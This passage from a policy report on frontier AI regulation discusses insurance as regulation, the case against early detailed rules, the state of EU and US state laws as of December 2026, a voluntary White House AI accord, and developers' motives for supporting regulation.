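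Insured companies may take less care, a problem called moral hazard. Insurers can reduce this problem by charging careless customers more, inspecting them or refusing to cover them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

Trout sees the least potential for insurance to reduce ordinary product accidents, because customers already press companies to prevent them. He sees the most potential for catastrophes that harm people other than customers, because market pressure is weak there, managers tend to be overconfident, and a company may not have enough money to pay for the damage. Insurance policies usually exclude these risks, so Trout does not expect the market to cover them unless governments require it.

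Trout proposes a narrow requirement that a few major AI developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through one shared mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned. Trout also favors liability rules that let victims claim compensation without proving carelessness, or that direct all claims to one company. Such rules would help where a developer, an application maker and a user could each blame the others.

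An example with invented numbers shows what compulsory cover could achieve. Suppose that five developers each own $100 billion, and that one of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. A safety measure would halve that chance. If the insurer sets its premium at the expected cost of claims, and the developer considers only its own money, the measure is worth:

| Insurance cover | Developer's expected cost per year | Saving from the safety measure |
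|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $50 million |
| $50 billion | $150 million | $75 million |
| $400 billion (everything the other four own) | $500 million | $250 million |
| Full cost of the harm, for comparison | $1,000 million | $500 million |

Insurance makes the developer value safety more, but even a mutual insurer that could take everything its members owned would close less than half of the gap. The savings also depend on the insurer noticing the safety measure and lowering the premium. Otherwise, the measure would still save the developer only $50 million.

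Car insurers paid for crash tests and could check the results against thousands of deaths. An insurer of AI catastrophes would have no comparable claims to learn from, so its premiums would rest on expert judgment. It could still inspect developers and study near misses such as the 2026 break-ins. If developers insured each other through a mutual, they would also have a reason to watch each other, because each would help pay for the others' failures. But an insurer owned by the developers might hesitate to offend them.

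Trout acknowledges that critics have found insurers underpricing policies to win business, and even helping customers hide information. He works for a company that insures AI risks, though he says it did not fund the research. His argument that catastrophes are the neglected risk does not depend on where he works, but his confidence that an insurer could price them deserves more caution.

### The case against detailed rules now

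Some researchers doubt that AI needs special rules or institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which were transformative but still "normal" in their sense. They expect ordinary safety practice, market pressure and sector-specific rules to be enough to manage AI's risks.

The history of engines and cars gives this view some support, since firms greatly improved safety by studying frequent failures. The main dispute is whether smaller failures that people can learn from will come before serious AI failures. The 2026 break-ins suggest that this will happen in at least some cases. But the two Comet crashes came without any earlier cabin failure in service, and de Havilland had tested the cabin carefully.

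A related argument is that rules written too early lock in poor methods. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares broad principles, such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", with specific rules, such as a requirement to follow a particular testing protocol. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to follow the wording of a rule rather than its purpose. Similarly, small SUVs in 2016 had weak passenger sides because car makers had designed them for the existing crash test.

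Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments set broad principles now, have regulators and outside experts closely watch how companies follow them, and add more specific rules as knowledge improves. They assume that developers understand safety methods better than regulators do but that developers' interests differ from the public's. If so, broad principles without close supervision would be the worst choice, because companies would decide for themselves what "safe" means.

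AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) takes a similar view of the American state laws. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

### The law in December 2026

No law in California, New York, Illinois or the European Union makes frontier AI developers wait for general safety approval before they release a model. The main rules are:

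| Place | Status in December 2026 | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Documentation, with risk assessment and incident reports for the most capable models |
| California | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents |
| New York | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar, with state registration for large developers |
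| Illinois | Audits begin in 2028 | Independent audit of compliance every year |
| US federal government | Voluntary accord only | Internal controls and outside evaluation |

The European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and medical devices, until December 2027 and August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). It did not postpone the power to fine the makers of general-purpose models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, whether these affected the EU, and what they changed afterwards. Campaigners want the Commission to use all its powers if necessary, including fines and removing models from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties rely on the companies' own declarations. The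 same reliance on company declarations allowed Boeing to withhold information about MCAS from the FAA.

California's law is more like drug monitoring than drug approval, because it mainly produces information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as trying to avoid both the risk of entrenching bad policies by acting early and the risk of leaving people exposed to serious harm by waiting. The law lets companies design their own safeguards, makes them disclose evidence, and gives officials a way to check. According to the report, California still needs to strengthen that checking. One of the report's authors has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, both of which the law covers.

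New York's law has more precise penalties. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also follow their own published safety frameworks and publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days. A company could therefore still drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did, as long as it disclosed the change.

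New York can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is $3 million about every 24 minutes. Private citizens cannot sue under the law, although they keep any other legal claims. The federal penalty in the Pinto case was also small, and much of the pressure on Ford came from victims' lawsuits. For most AI harms in New York, that pressure would have to come from lawsuits under existing liability law.

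According to *United States*, an overview by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, bills in Congress would require outside audits and tests before release, and would create ways to shut down dangerous systems. None has become law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and more than half of voters in one exit poll said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). These results make a federal law more likely, but what it would contain is still undecided.

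For now, federal policy relies on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists what each company promised:

1. It will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for unintended hacking.
2. An internal team will check that these controls work.
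3. An independent outside evaluator will check them too.
4. A committee of its board will oversee the process and make sure that the company fixes problems.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common evaluator or single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own test, as European car makers did before Euro NCAP. The signatories promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. The accord could become much more useful if they adopt a common test and publish the results.

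### Why developers ask for rules

In the accord, the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law. Some had already supported binding rules. In 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that OpenAI supported licensing with risk assessments before release, and *Certified Safe* lists Dario Amodei among the supporters of approval.

The generous explanation, which fits the airlines of 1926, is that a law can restrain reckless rivals when careful companies cannot. Rules that apply to everyone would also let a company slow down without falling behind. Anthropic has said it will not slow down alone unless it has a significant lead.

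Critics suspect that large companies want rules because smaller rivals could not afford to comply. *Certified Safe* concedes that its own plan might be too expensive for small or new firms, which might need subsidies. The concern applies less to New York's law, which imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Companies may also support a mild national law to escape stricter state ones. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, and companies' responses may offer some evidence of their motives. A company that mainly wants to restrain reckless rivals has little reason to oppose that change, although it could reasonably prefer one set of rules to fifty. If companies praise regulation in public but lobby for the bill to override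 stricter state laws too, it will look more likely that they want to escape those laws.
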